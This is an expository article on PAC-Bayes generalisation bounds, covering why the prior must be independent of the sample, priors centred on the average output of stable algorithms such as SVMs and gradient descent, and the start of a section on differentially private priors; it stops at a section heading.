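# Stable and Differentially Private Priors in PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds

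## The PAC-Bayes bound and why its prior may not be fitted to the sample

In statistical learning theory, a PAC-Bayes bound limits how much worse a randomised predictor does on new data than on the examples used to train it. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. "Bayes" refers to the two probability distributions that the bound compares, a prior and a posterior, though neither has to express anyone's beliefs. Shawe-Taylor and Williamson started the subject in 1997, and David McAllester proved the first bounds of this kind soon afterwards.

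The largest term in a PAC-Bayes bound is usually the distance between the prior and the posterior, the distribution that training produces. The prior normally has to be chosen before anyone looks at the training data, so it tends to lie far from the posterior, which makes the guarantee weak. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn the prior from the training data without losing the guarantee. One way is to compute the prior with a stable or differentially private algorithm, whose result barely changes when any single example is replaced. This can work because the step that fails in the ordinary proof does so when the prior follows the data too closely, and these algorithms limit how closely it can.

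### Risk, prior and posterior

A learner has a sample S of n training examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution D. A loss function gives each prediction a number between 0 and 1. In classification, this is usually 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk L(h) of a predictor h is its average loss on new examples from D, which the learner cannot compute because D is unknown. The empirical risk L̂(h) is the average loss on the sample. A spam filter that mislabels 2 of the 10 emails in its sample has an empirical risk of 0.2, while its risk, the error rate on all future mail from the same source, might be 0.3.

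A randomised predictor is a probability distribution Q over predictors. For each new input, one draws a predictor from Q and uses its answer. The risk L(Q) and empirical risk L̂(Q) are the averages, under Q, of the individual predictors' risks and empirical risks. If filter A has an empirical risk of 0.2, filter B has one of 0.4, and Q picks A three times in four, then L̂(Q) is 0.25. For a neural network, Q is typically a Gaussian distribution over the weights, centred on their trained values.

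The posterior is the distribution Q whose risk one wants to bound. It may depend on the sample in any way and need not come from Bayes' rule. The prior P is a reference distribution over the same predictors. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes it as an auxiliary construction for deriving the bound, with no assumption that it reflects the real world. A poor choice of prior makes the bound loose but leaves it valid.

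The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

KL(Q, P) = the average, over h drawn from Q, of ln(Q(h) / P(h)).

The KL term is 0 when the prior and posterior are the same and positive otherwise. If the prior gives the two spam filters equal weight and the posterior gives them 0.75 and 0.25, the KL term is 0.13. If the posterior puts all its weight on filter A, the term is ln 2, or 0.69. Alquier (2021) shows in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* that when the posterior selects a single predictor h, the term is ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the prior's weight on h. The term is therefore large for predictors to which the prior gave little weight.

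Gaussian distributions over network weights give an equally simple formula. When P and Q have the same spread σ in every direction, the KL term is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². A value of 3,000 then corresponds to centres about 77σ apart, which in a network with a million weights is an average shift of only 0.08σ per weight.

The bound also uses the same divergence between two coin flips, written in lower case, to compare an empirical risk q with a risk p:

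kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The same gap between two probabilities gives a larger kl near zero than near one half. For example, kl(0, 0.1) is 0.105, while kl(0.45, 0.55) is only 0.020. Correspondingly, over a long run of flips, a coin with a 10% chance of heads is much less likely to show no heads than a coin with a 55% chance of heads is to show 45% heads.

### The bound and how to read a risk from it

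The version on which most later work builds is due to Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, a paper that first circulated in 2004. Fix a prior P and a confidence parameter δ, the probability with which the bound may fail. For n of at least 8, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(L̂(Q), L(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q, P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every posterior at once, so a learner can look at the sample, try many posteriors and keep the best one. Seldin compares this to a restaurant where guests pay at the exit for what they chose from the menu. Older bounds, based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, are more like a buffet with a fixed price, because they depend on the richness of the whole set of predictors, whatever the learner selects. If a learner under PAC-Bayes keeps Q = P, the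 KL term is zero and the bound is close to the ordinary guarantee for a predictor chosen without seeing the sample.

If c is the right-hand side of the inequality, the risk is at most the largest p for which kl(L̂(Q), p) ≤ c. There is no simple formula for this p, but a computer finds it easily. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) uses Newton's method. Pinsker's inequality gives a simpler upper bound on the risk, L̂(Q) + √(c/2), and a refined form gives L̂(Q) + √(2L̂(Q)c) + 2c.

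MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has n = 60,000 training images. With δ = 0.05, an empirical risk of 0.02 and a KL term of 3,000, the logarithm is 9.2, so c = 3,009.2 / 60,000 = 0.0502, and the inversion gives a risk of at most 0.099. Other values of the KL term give the following bounds on the risk.

| KL term | Inverting kl | Pinsker | Refined Pinsker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.023 |
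| 300 | 0.038 | 0.071 | 0.045 |
| 3,000 | 0.099 | 0.178 | 0.165 |
| 30,000 | 0.448 | 0.520 | 1.162 |

At a KL term of 3,000, using Pinsker's inequality instead of the exact inverse nearly doubles the bound. Dziugaite and Roy note that this shortcut is loosest when the empirical risk is close to zero, because the exact inverse is then about c and the shortcut is of order √c. They still used it in training because it gives a useful gradient even where the bound exceeds 1. The last bound in the table is vacuous, meaning it is no better than the trivial bound of 1.

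PAC-Bayes bounds can easily be vacuous. Alquier considers a small network with 10,000 inputs and 100 hidden units, in which every weight is either +1 or −1, and gives all 2^1,000,100 such networks equal prior probability. A posterior concentrated on any one network therefore has a KL divergence of about 693,000 from the prior. With 10,000 training examples, perfect accuracy on them and δ = 0.05, a Pinsker-type bound on the error rate is about 5.9. (Alquier prints 13.58, which does not follow from these figures, but either value is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.)

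Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained the posterior to minimise the bound itself. On a two-class version of MNIST, they obtained error bounds of 16–22% for networks with far more weights than training examples. These were the first nonvacuous bounds for such networks, although the error on held-out data was around 3%. Their prior was a Gaussian whose centre did not depend on the sample.

### The proof, and the step that needs a fixed prior

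Maurer and Seldin use the same ingredients in slightly different orders. For a predictor h and a sample S, let G(h, S) = n · kl(L̂(h), L(h)), which is large when the loss of h on the sample is far from its expected loss. Let E_Q, E_P and E_S denote averages over predictors drawn from the posterior Q, predictors drawn from the prior P, and samples S.

**Change of measure.** For any function f of the predictor and any two distributions,

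E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q, P) + ln E_P[e^f].

To see this, rewrite f as the logarithm of (Q/P) · e^f · (P/Q). Under Q, the logarithm of the factor Q/P averages to the KL term. What remains is the average of a logarithm, and by Jensen's inequality this is at most the logarithm of the average, ln E_Q[e^f · P/Q]. The weights Q cancel and leave ln E_P[e^f]. Now put G in the place of f. Because kl is convex, n · kl(L̂(Q), L(Q)) is at most E_Q[G], and therefore

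n · kl(L̂(Q), L(Q)) ≤ KL(Q, P) + ln Z(S), where Z(S) = E_P[e^G(h, S)].

The inequality holds deterministically, for every sample and every Q. The last term, which contains Z(S), does not depend on Q, so bounding Z(S) with high probability is enough to give one bound that holds for all posteriors at once.

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative random quantity exceeds its mean by a factor of more than 1/δ with probability at most δ. So Z(S) is at most E_S[Z(S)]/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Maurer identifies this as the loosest step in the proof.

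**Swapping the averages.** The mean of Z(S) is an average over samples of an average over predictors. Reverse the order:

E_S E_P[e^G(h, S)] = E_P E_S[e^G(h, S)].

Seldin can swap the two averages because the prior is independent of S. When P is the same distribution for every sample, averaging over S and over hypotheses drawn from P gives the same result in either order. If P changed with S, the right-hand side would not make sense, because there would be no single P for the outer average.

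**The exponential moment.** After the swap, h stays put while the sample varies, and L̂(h) is simply the average of n independent losses with mean L(h). Maurer proves that E_S[e^G] is then at most 2√n. The argument first shows that losses of exactly 0 or 1 are the worst case. The number k of mistakes then follows a binomial distribution, and multiplying the probability of k mistakes by the matching value of e^G cancels the unknown risk altogether. What is left is the sum, over k from 0 to n, of

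C(n, k) · (k/n)^k · ((n − k)/n)^(n−k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of n. The terms for k = 0 and k = n equal exactly 1 each. Stirling's formula for factorials shows that the others add up to roughly √(πn/2), and the total stays below 2√n once n reaches 8.

Combining the four steps and dividing by n gives the theorem. Maurer also shows that for losses of 0 or 1 the exponential moment is at least √n, so this method of proof cannot remove the logarithm of n from the bound.

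*PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2020) examines where the proof uses the customary assumptions. The prior must be independent of the sample only for the swap of expectations, which allows the use of existing estimates such as Maurer's. The rest of the proof works for a prior that depends on the data, provided that the mean of Z(S) can be bounded in another way.

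### A lookup table as its own prior

An extreme example shows how much depends on the swap. Suppose that each label is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, independent of the input, and that no input ever occurs twice. Every predictor then has a risk of exactly 0.5. But a lookup table built from the sample, which stores each training input with its label and returns 0 for any other input, has an empirical risk of 0.

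If the prior and the posterior both put all their weight on this table, they are identical and the KL term is 0. With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side of the bound is c = 9.2 / 60,000 = 0.00015. For an empirical risk of 0, inverting the bound gives exactly p = 1 − e^(−c), which is also about 0.00015. The table should therefore err on at most about 15 new inputs in 100,000, but it errs on half of them. The same thing happens with every sample, so an unlucky sample does not explain the failure.

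When the prior is fitted to the sample, the change of measure and Markov's inequality still hold, but the expectations over the sample and the prior can no longer be exchanged. If the prior puts all its mass on a lookup table that memorises the sample, the table can have an empirical risk of 0 and a risk of 0.5. Since kl(0, 0.5) = ln 2, Z(S), the mean of exp(n kl) under the prior, equals 2^n for every sample, and so does its mean over samples. The proof needs that mean to be at most 2√n, which is about 490 for n = 60,000. With the correct value and a posterior equal to the prior, the theorem gives only kl ≤ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)/n, which is true but too weak to rule out a risk of 0.5.

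A table written down before the sample arrived could also match all n labels by accident, making e^G equal to 2^n, but this happens with probability 2^(−n). The match therefore contributes 2^n · 2^(−n) = 1 to the expectation of e^G, which is the k = 0 term in Maurer's sum. Fitting the prior to the sample makes the match certain, while the bound still assumes it has probability 2^(−n).

Trained neural networks can behave much like the lookup table. Zhang and colleagues trained deep networks by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, and reached almost zero training error even after replacing the labels with random ones. Dziugaite and Roy were responding to these experiments in 2017. The lookup-table argument would apply to a real network if the prior were centred on the trained weights.

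A learner can choose a prior after seeing the sample if it picks from a list fixed beforehand. If each of K listed priors gets a share δ/K of the failure probability, all K bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and the learner may use the smallest. This adds ln K to the numerator, which for a thousand priors is 6.9, small beside a KL term of 3,000. Dziugaite and Roy tuned the variance of their 2017 prior this way, using an infinite list with shrinking shares of δ. A list with a matching lookup table for every possible sample would need at least 2^n entries. That adds at least n ln 2 to the numerator, about 41,600 for n = 60,000, and raises the bound to just above 0.5, as it should.

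### Priors that depend on the distribution

The swap requires the prior to stay the same when the sample changes. The prior may depend on the unknown data distribution D, because D stays the same too. The theorem as stated therefore allows a distribution-dependent prior, which is set by D but not by the sample. It does not allow a data-dependent prior, which is computed from the sample. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2018) builds on this distinction. It attributes large KL terms to priors chosen without using D, a restriction the theorem does not impose.

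Alquier gives an example that goes back to Olivier Catoni's work. It takes any distribution over predictors and reweights each predictor h by exp(−β · L(h)), where L(h) is the true risk and β is a positive constant, so that predictors with a low true risk gain weight. The theorem permits this prior, and it is useful in theoretical arguments, but nobody can compute it because the formula contains the risk that the bound is meant to estimate.

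One can also ask which prior would be best for a given learning algorithm. Let Q(S) be the posterior that the algorithm produces from sample S. In *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) define the oracle prior as the average of these posteriors over samples drawn from D, P̄ = E_S[Q(S)]. They credit Langford and Blum with first posing the problem in 2003. If 80% of possible samples lead the algorithm to choose spam filter A and 20% lead it to choose B, the oracle prior gives A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2.

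This choice minimises the KL term on average over samples, because for any prior P

E_S[KL(Q(S), P)] = E_S[KL(Q(S), P̄)] + KL(P̄, P).

The identity follows from splitting ln(Q/P) into ln(Q/P̄) + ln(P̄/P) and averaging over samples, which replaces Q with P̄ in the second part. The first term on the right does not depend on P. It is the mutual information between the sample and the predictor drawn from the posterior, which measures how much the predictor reveals about the data. The second term is never negative and is zero only when P = P̄. In the spam example, the average of KL(Q, P) is ln 2 = 0.69 for an equal-weight prior and 0.50 for the oracle prior, and the difference of 0.19 is KL(P̄, P).

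When the KL term enters the bound linearly and the whole sample goes into the empirical risk, the oracle prior therefore gives the smallest expected bound. When the KL term sits inside a concave function, such as the square root from Pinsker's inequality, Dziugaite and colleagues note that the oracle prior minimises only an upper limit on the expected bound. In either case, no prior that ignores the sample can bring the average KL term below the mutual information between the sample and the algorithm's output. This mutual information is high when the output varies a great deal from one sample to the next.

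Nobody can compute the oracle prior in practice either. It is an average over samples from D, and a learner has only one sample and hence one posterior to average. Knowing D would not be enough for neural networks because, as Dziugaite and colleagues remark, there is no usable description of how the weights found by stochastic gradient descent are distributed over samples. P̄ can be estimated from data, but an estimate from the same S that goes into the bound is a data-dependent prior, so the swap is no longer justified.

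Setting aside part of the sample for the prior avoids the difficulty but leaves a smaller n in the bound. In 2018, Dziugaite and Roy proposed using the whole sample for both the prior and the bound, while restricting how the prior depends on the sample. Their intuition was that a prior that changes very little when any one example is replaced should reflect D and not the accidents of S. The lookup table is the opposite extreme, since replacing one example always produces a different table and therefore a prior that has no overlap with the old one. Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, have since applied the approach to networks with up to 13 million weights, far more than they consider possible with priors chosen without data. Making the intuition exact requires determining when a prior may be learned from the same sample that the bound uses,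 and how much the bound must then grow.

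## Priors centred on the average output of a stable algorithm

A prior may depend on the data distribution D even though nobody knows D. *PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors* (Rivasplata, Parrado-Hernández and colleagues, 2018) uses such a prior to derive a bound for stable learning algorithms. The prior is a Gaussian centred on the algorithm's average output over samples of size n drawn from D. The learner cannot compute this centre, but bounding the KL term only requires an upper limit on the distance between the centre and the algorithm's output on the actual sample. If the algorithm is stable, that distance is probably small.

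Estimating a mean works the same way. Suppose an algorithm receives 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1 and returns their average. Its average output over all possible samples is the true mean of the distribution, which is unknown. Replacing one number changes the result by at most 1/10,000, so by a standard inequality the result is within 0.014 of the true mean with probability at least 95%. Rivasplata and colleagues extended this reasoning from a single number to a vector of weights.

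### Stability of the output and stability of the loss

Let A(S) be the weight vector a learning algorithm returns for the sample S. The hypothesis sensitivity β_n is the largest possible distance ‖A(S) − A(S′)‖ between the outputs for two samples S and S′ of n examples that differ in only one example. The maximum covers all such pairs, including those that D would almost never produce. If two samples differ in k examples, their outputs are at most kβ_n apart. The weights may lie in any Hilbert space, a possibly infinite-dimensional vector space with lengths and angles.

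An older and better-known definition concerns the loss. According to Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, an algorithm has uniform stability β if removing any example from any sample changes the loss on any input by at most β. Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most 2β. For losses between 0 and 1, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

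risk ≤ empirical risk + 2β + (4nβ + 1) · √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

This is useful when β shrinks about as fast as 1/n. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that an algorithm that simply minimises the training error does not usually meet that condition, because it follows individual examples too closely.

Bousquet and Elisseeff's definition of uniform stability fails for the plain count of classification errors. If removing an example ever flips one predicted label, the loss on that input changes by 1, so the uniform stability is 1, which is useless. Otherwise it is 0, and the algorithm always returns the same classifier. They therefore use a smoother loss that also penalises correct predictions made with little confidence.

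Hypothesis sensitivity involves no loss function, so it avoids this problem. If the loss is ρ-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most ρ times the distance between two weight vectors, a sensitivity of β_n implies that replacing an example changes the loss by at most ρβ_n. The converse is false, because doubling all the weights of a linear classifier can move the weight vector a long way without changing any predicted label. Rivasplata and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is close to the "uniform argument stability" that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2017, which differs mainly in ignoring samples of probability zero.

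### From stability to a bound

The posterior Q is a Gaussian centred on the output A(S), with variance σ² in every direction. The prior P is a Gaussian with the same variance, centred on the expected output E[A(S)]. The formula for two Gaussians of equal spread then gives

KL(Q, P) = ‖A(S) − E[A(S)]‖² / (2σ²).

P is the same distribution whichever sample arrives, so the swap of averages in the ordinary proof remains valid. Of all Gaussians with this variance, P also has the smallest KL term on average over samples. (The oracle prior, the average of the posteriors themselves, would do slightly better, but it is not a Gaussian.)

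The remaining task is to bound the distance between A(S) and its average. Replacing all n examples one at a time shows only that this distance is at most nβ_n, but it is typically much smaller because the effects of independent examples partly cancel. Rivasplata and colleagues prove this in two steps.

The mean distance between A(S) and E[A(S)] is at most √n · β_n. The proof follows the expected output given the first i examples, which equals E[A(S)] when i = 0 and A(S) when i = n. Revealing example i moves this expectation by at most β_n, because changing that example alone changes the output by at most β_n. Each move has mean zero given the earlier examples, so the cross terms between moves vanish on average and the mean squared distance is at most nβ_n². The bound on the mean distance follows by Jensen's inequality.

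McDiarmid's inequality applies to a real-valued function of n independent examples. If replacing any one example changes the function by at most c, the function exceeds its mean by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2ε²/(nc²)). A(S) is a vector, but the distance ‖A(S) − E[A(S)]‖ is a real number. By the triangle inequality, replacing an example changes this distance by at most β_n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance therefore exceeds its mean by at most β_n√(n ln(1/δ)/2).

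Adding the two parts gives a version of McDiarmid's inequality for vectors:

‖A(S) − E[A(S)]‖ ≤ √n · β_n · (1 + √(½ ln(1/δ))).

The factor in brackets is 2.22 for δ = 0.05. The number of weights does not appear, so the inequality holds equally in infinitely many dimensions. Putting this distance into the KL term and the KL term into a standard PAC-Bayes bound gives the main theorem. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

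kl(L̂(Q), L(Q)) ≤ [ (nβ_n² / (2σ²)) · (1 + √(½ ln(1/δ)))² + ln((n + 1)/δ) ] / n

whenever the empirical risk is below the risk. The failure probability is 2δ because the PAC-Bayes bound and the distance bound can each fail with probability δ. Everything on the right is known in advance, provided that β_n is known.

After division by n, the stability term is a multiple of β_n²/σ², so it would still fall as 1/n if the sensitivity were of order 1/√n. In Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound, a uniform stability of order 1/√n leaves a term that does not shrink as n grows. However, sensitivity and uniform stability measure different things, and the 2018 theorem covers only a classifier with Gaussian noise in its weights.

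In infinitely many dimensions, a vector with independent Gaussian noise of equal variance in every coordinate has infinite length, so it lies outside the Hilbert space. In the published NIPS (2018) reviews of the paper, one referee asked whether the KL formula still holds in this case. It does, because the two centres are a finite distance apart. The predictions are also well defined, because the noise in the output for a given input is an infinite sum that converges with probability one.

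### Support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) sorts inputs into two classes, labelled −1 and +1. It turns an input x into a feature vector φ(x) and predicts the sign of the inner product ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, where w is the weight vector. Training chooses the w that minimises

(λ/2)‖w‖² + the average over the sample of max(0, 1 − y⟨w, φ(x)⟩).

The second part is the hinge loss, which is zero only if the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. The constant λ sets the penalty on large weights, and this penalty makes the algorithm stable.

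To see why, let w be the solution for the full sample and w′ the solution when the loss of example i is left out. The penalty makes each objective strongly curved, so its value at the other solution exceeds its minimum by at least (λ/2)‖w − w′‖². Adding the two inequalities cancels everything except the loss of example i, and gives

λ‖w − w′‖² ≤ (hinge loss of w′ on example i − hinge loss of w on example i) / n.

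If feature vectors have length at most 1, as they do with the Gaussian kernel, the two hinge losses differ by at most ‖w − w′‖. Therefore ‖w − w′‖ ≤ 1/(λn). Replacing an example means removing one and adding another, so β_n is at most 2/(λn). Bousquet and Elisseeff derived the equivalent result in 2002, and Rivasplata and colleagues adapted it to their definition.

The table gives the resulting bounds for n = 10,000, σ² = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The last column is for the case where the noisy classifier mislabels 10% of the sample.

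| λ | β_n at most | Distance to average output at most | KL term at most | Right-hand side | Risk at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.44 | 1.0 | 0.0013 | 0.116 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 4.4 | 99 | 0.011 | 0.151 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 44 | 9,891 | 0.99 | 0.761 |

The KL term grows with the inverse square of λ, so making the penalty ten times weaker makes the term a hundred times larger. At λ = 0.001 the bound is between 0.5 and 1, which is useless because random guessing between two classes has a risk of 0.5. At λ = 0.01, the crude limit nβ_n on the distance is 200, which would give a KL term of 200,000.

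A larger σ² also reduces the KL term, but the noise causes more mistakes. With feature vectors of length 1, the noisy classifier mislabels an example with probability 1 − F(y⟨w, φ(x)⟩/σ), where F is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. At σ² = 0.1, an example with an output of 1 on the correct side is mislabelled in 0.08% of draws, and one with an output of 0.2 in 26%. Raising σ² to 1 divides the KL term by ten but raises the error on the first example to 16%. A large λ shrinks the weights and hence the outputs, so the same noise flips more labels.

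The obvious alternative is a prior centred at zero, which gives a KL term of ‖w‖²/(2σ²). The hinge loss at w = 0 is 1 on every example, so the trained weights must satisfy (λ/2)‖w‖² ≤ 1. At λ = 0.01 the KL term from a prior at zero is therefore at most 1,000, against 99 for the prior at the expected output. At λ = 0.001 the two limits are 10,000 and 9,891, so the stability argument gives almost no improvement over simply bounding the weights. With the prior at zero, the learner can also measure ‖w‖ after training and use the actual KL term, which may be far smaller than the limit. The learner cannot measure the distance from w to its unknown average, so the stability-based bound must always use the worst case.

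### Experiments on two small datasets

Rivasplata and colleagues trained SVMs with a Gaussian kernel on five standard datasets from the public UCI Machine Learning Repository, using 80% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing. They reported results for only PIM (768 examples, 8 features) and RIN (7,200 examples, 20 features), because these were the extremes and the others behaved similarly.

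For each dataset they tried a 7 × 7 grid of settings. One axis was the kernel width, from an eighth to eight times the median distance between training points. The other was C = 1/(λn), the usual parameter in SVM software, which covered a factor of about a thousand. In terms of C, the limit on the sensitivity is simply β_n ≤ 2C. At each setting the authors compared four bounds:

- their own, with the prior at the expected weights
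- the PAC-Bayes bound with the prior at zero, which they describe as one of the best available
- Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound, which uses uniform stability and the hinge loss
- the 2017 bound of Liu and colleagues, which uses the stability of the output and the hinge loss

The two hinge-loss bounds were trivial at almost every setting. With a small C the SVM's outputs are small, and a correctly classified point with an output of magnitude 0.2 still has a hinge loss of 0.8, so the empirical hinge loss was much higher than the training error. A large C reduced the hinge loss but made the stability terms too large. In the example above with λ = 0.01, Bousquet and Elisseeff's formula adds 4.9 to the empirical hinge loss and Liu and colleagues' formula adds 0.23, while the new bound adds 0.05 to an empirical error of 0.1.

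The results were closer against the bound with the prior at zero. On PIM, the new bound was tighter almost everywhere for C below 0.5. On RIN, it was tighter only for small C and within a certain range of kernel widths. It became loose on both datasets as C grew, while the bound with the prior at zero depended on C only weakly, if at all. The new bound was a better guide to choosing settings on RIN, where the setting that minimised it had a test error of about 0.12, much lower than that of the setting that minimised the bound with the prior at zero. A learner can also compute both bounds and keep the smaller one by splitting δ between them, which adds only ln 2 to the numerator.

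The paper reports results for only one split of each dataset, though it says that the qualitative picture did not depend on the split. The PIM test set has only 154 examples, so few that the bound with the prior at zero sometimes fell below the measured test error by chance. The paper chooses σ² by numerically optimising the bound, and it allows for the repeated evaluations by giving the τ-th one a failure probability of δ/(τ(τ + 1)). Strictly, this correction covers a list of variances fixed before the sample arrives, whereas the optimiser chose each value after seeing the data. A fixed grid, such as the one Dziugaite and Roy used in 2017, would fix this, and a grid of 100 values would add only 4.6 to the numerator.

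In the preprint, Rivasplata and colleagues state that their bound appears to be the first stability-based bound to give non-trivial values. One referee objected that Celisse and Guedj had derived bounds from a weaker notion of stability in 2016, and asked for narrower wording. The abstract in the conference proceedings limits the claim to bounds based on uniform hypothesis stability. The comparison is also out of date, because bounds based on the stability of the loss have improved a great deal. In *Algorithmic Stability I*, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026) proved that, for a deterministic algorithm with uniform stability β and losses between 0 and 1, the gap between risk and empirical risk is at most of order β ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n). This removes the factor of √n in the 2002 result and the factor of ln n that remained in the best later one. They also showed that the order cannot be improved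 in the worst case. Such bounds apply to the trained classifier itself and need no noise in its weights.

### Gradient descent and the worst case

SVMs were the only worked example in the 2018 paper, and one referee doubted that a single example was convincing. The reply in the paper is that the theorem covers any algorithm that minimises a suitably penalised training loss. The paper suggests neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent as a future application, once someone works out their sensitivity coefficients.

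This is possible for convex losses. Zhou, Lei and Kabán (2023), in *Toward Better PAC-Bayes Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, analyse gradient descent that takes one example at a time. If the loss is convex and smooth and the step size η is small enough, a step on the same example never moves two weight vectors further apart. Only steps on the replaced example can increase the distance, each by at most 2ρη for a ρ-Lipschitz loss. If the order of the examples is fixed in advance, β_n is therefore at most 2ρη times the number of visits to the most visited example. With ρ = 1 and η = 0.01, a single pass through 10,000 examples gives β_n = 0.02, as for the SVM with λ = 0.01, so the 2018 theorem again gives a right-hand side of 0.011 at σ² = 0.1.

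Neural networks have non-convex losses, so a gradient step on the same example can push two weight vectors further apart. If the gradient changes by at most s times the distance between weight vectors, each step can multiply that distance by up to 1 + sη. With s = 1 and η = 0.01, 10,000 steps can multiply it by up to about 10^43. Actual training runs need not diverge this much, but β_n is a maximum over all samples, and this argument gives no smaller bound on it.

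Smaller steps improve stability. London (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Randomized Learning with Application to Stochastic Gradient Descent*, adapts earlier results to step sizes of at most η/t at step t. When the number of steps is proportional to n, the stability of the loss is of order 1/n up to logarithms in the convex case, and n^(−1/(1 + sη)) in the non-convex case. The non-convex rate is n^(−10/11) at sη = 0.1, close to the convex one, but only n^(−1/2) at sη = 1, where London's bounds become weak or vacuous. The constants also depend on s, which is hard to bound for a deep network.

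London's analysis combines PAC-Bayes with stability differently from the 2018 paper. It treats gradient descent as a deterministic procedure with a random input, the order in which it visits the examples. The prior and the posterior are distributions over these orders. A uniform prior is the natural choice and does not depend on the data values, so the averages can be swapped. The posterior may favour difficult examples, and the KL term measures how far it departs from uniform sampling. Stability is needed because the predictor that a given order produces still depends on the sample.

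The best of London's bounds requires stability both when an example changes and when one entry in the order changes, and London could prove the second property only for strongly convex objectives. Even for these objectives, the bound can be vacuous. With a 1-Lipschitz loss between 0 and 1, 10,000 examples, 10,000 steps, uniform sampling and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap between risk and empirical risk is 0.17 if the strong convexity constant is 1, but 1.56 if the constant is 0.1. London also trained a convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 image dataset with a sampling rule that favours difficult examples. Training error fell faster than under uniform sampling, but the experiment did not test the bounds.

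Zhou and colleagues removed the requirement of strong convexity. They let the stability coefficient vary with the random order and require only that it rarely rises far above its mean. Gradient descent with uniform sampling meets this condition because it rarely visits one example far more often than the others. Up to a constant, their bound on the gap is

(KL(Q, P) + ln(1/δ)) · max(β̄ ln² n, 1/√n),

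where β̄ is the mean stability coefficient under the prior. It reaches the rate 1/√n, apart from logarithms, once β̄ is of order 1/√n, whereas London's bound needs β̄ of order 1/n. In exchange, the KL term enters directly and not under a square root, so London's bound is better when the KL term is very large. The constant is unspecified, which means that the theorem gives a rate of convergence and no numerical guarantee. The applications are all to convex losses. *Randomized Pairwise Learning with Adaptive Sampling* (2025) uses the same condition for learning from pairs of examples, as in ranking. Zhou and colleagues leave open how priors over the order of examples compare with the usual priors over weights.

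There are two ways to reduce the dependence on the worst case. One is to replace nβ_n² by the variance of the algorithm's output, as *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms* (Maurer, 2024) does. The variance is never larger and can be much smaller under a favourable D, but it depends on D, so a learner must still limit it to get a numerical bound. The other way is to change the algorithm so that its stability is easier to prove. *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (2026) studies algorithms that average their outputs over many randomly perturbed versions of the data. It bounds their stability in terms of how the data are perturbed, and the result extends to outputs in a Hilbert space. Sufficiently noisy perturbations would also make the original and altered data hard to tell apart, which is a form of privacy, but the paper finds that its direct stability bounds are much tighter than those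 that follow from privacy.

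## Differential privacy and max-information

The 2018 theorem for stable algorithms centres the prior on a point that nobody can compute. A learner who computes the prior from the sample needs a limit on how much the prior can reveal about that sample. Small hypothesis sensitivity does not provide this limit, because the last digits of a weight vector can encode the entire sample while hardly moving the vector.

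Differential privacy is a stronger form of stability that rules this out. It was developed for publishing statistics about confidential records. In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017; journal version of a 2006 paper), a trusted server protects the people in a database by adding random noise to each answer it gives about the data. The same noise also limits overfitting. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014), an analyst chooses each new question after seeing earlier answers from the same data. A learner who chooses a prior after seeing the sample is in a similar position.

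### Stability of the output distribution

A randomised algorithm A receives a sample S and draws its output from a distribution that depends on S. The algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for every two samples S and S′ that differ in one example and every set O of possible outputs,

P(A(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(A(S′) ∈ O).

The probabilities refer only to the algorithm's own randomness. The samples are fixed, and the condition, like hypothesis sensitivity, covers every such pair. Because S and S′ can be swapped, the ratio of the two probabilities always lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε. With ε = 0.1, an output that has probability 0.20 on one sample has a probability between 0.181 and 0.221 on the other. A test that uses the output to guess which sample produced it, and is equally likely to be wrong whichever sample was used, then errs at least 47.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

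*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) uses the name "max-KL stability" for differential privacy. Differential privacy limits the largest value of the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas the KL divergence is its average. Bassily and colleagues stress that the property is useful even when the data are not about people.

A deterministic algorithm is ε-differentially private only if its output is the same for every sample. If its output ever changes, it changes for some pair of samples S and S′ that differ in one example. The output for S then has probability 1 on S and 0 on S′, which violates the definition for every finite ε.

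### Noise, post-processing and group privacy

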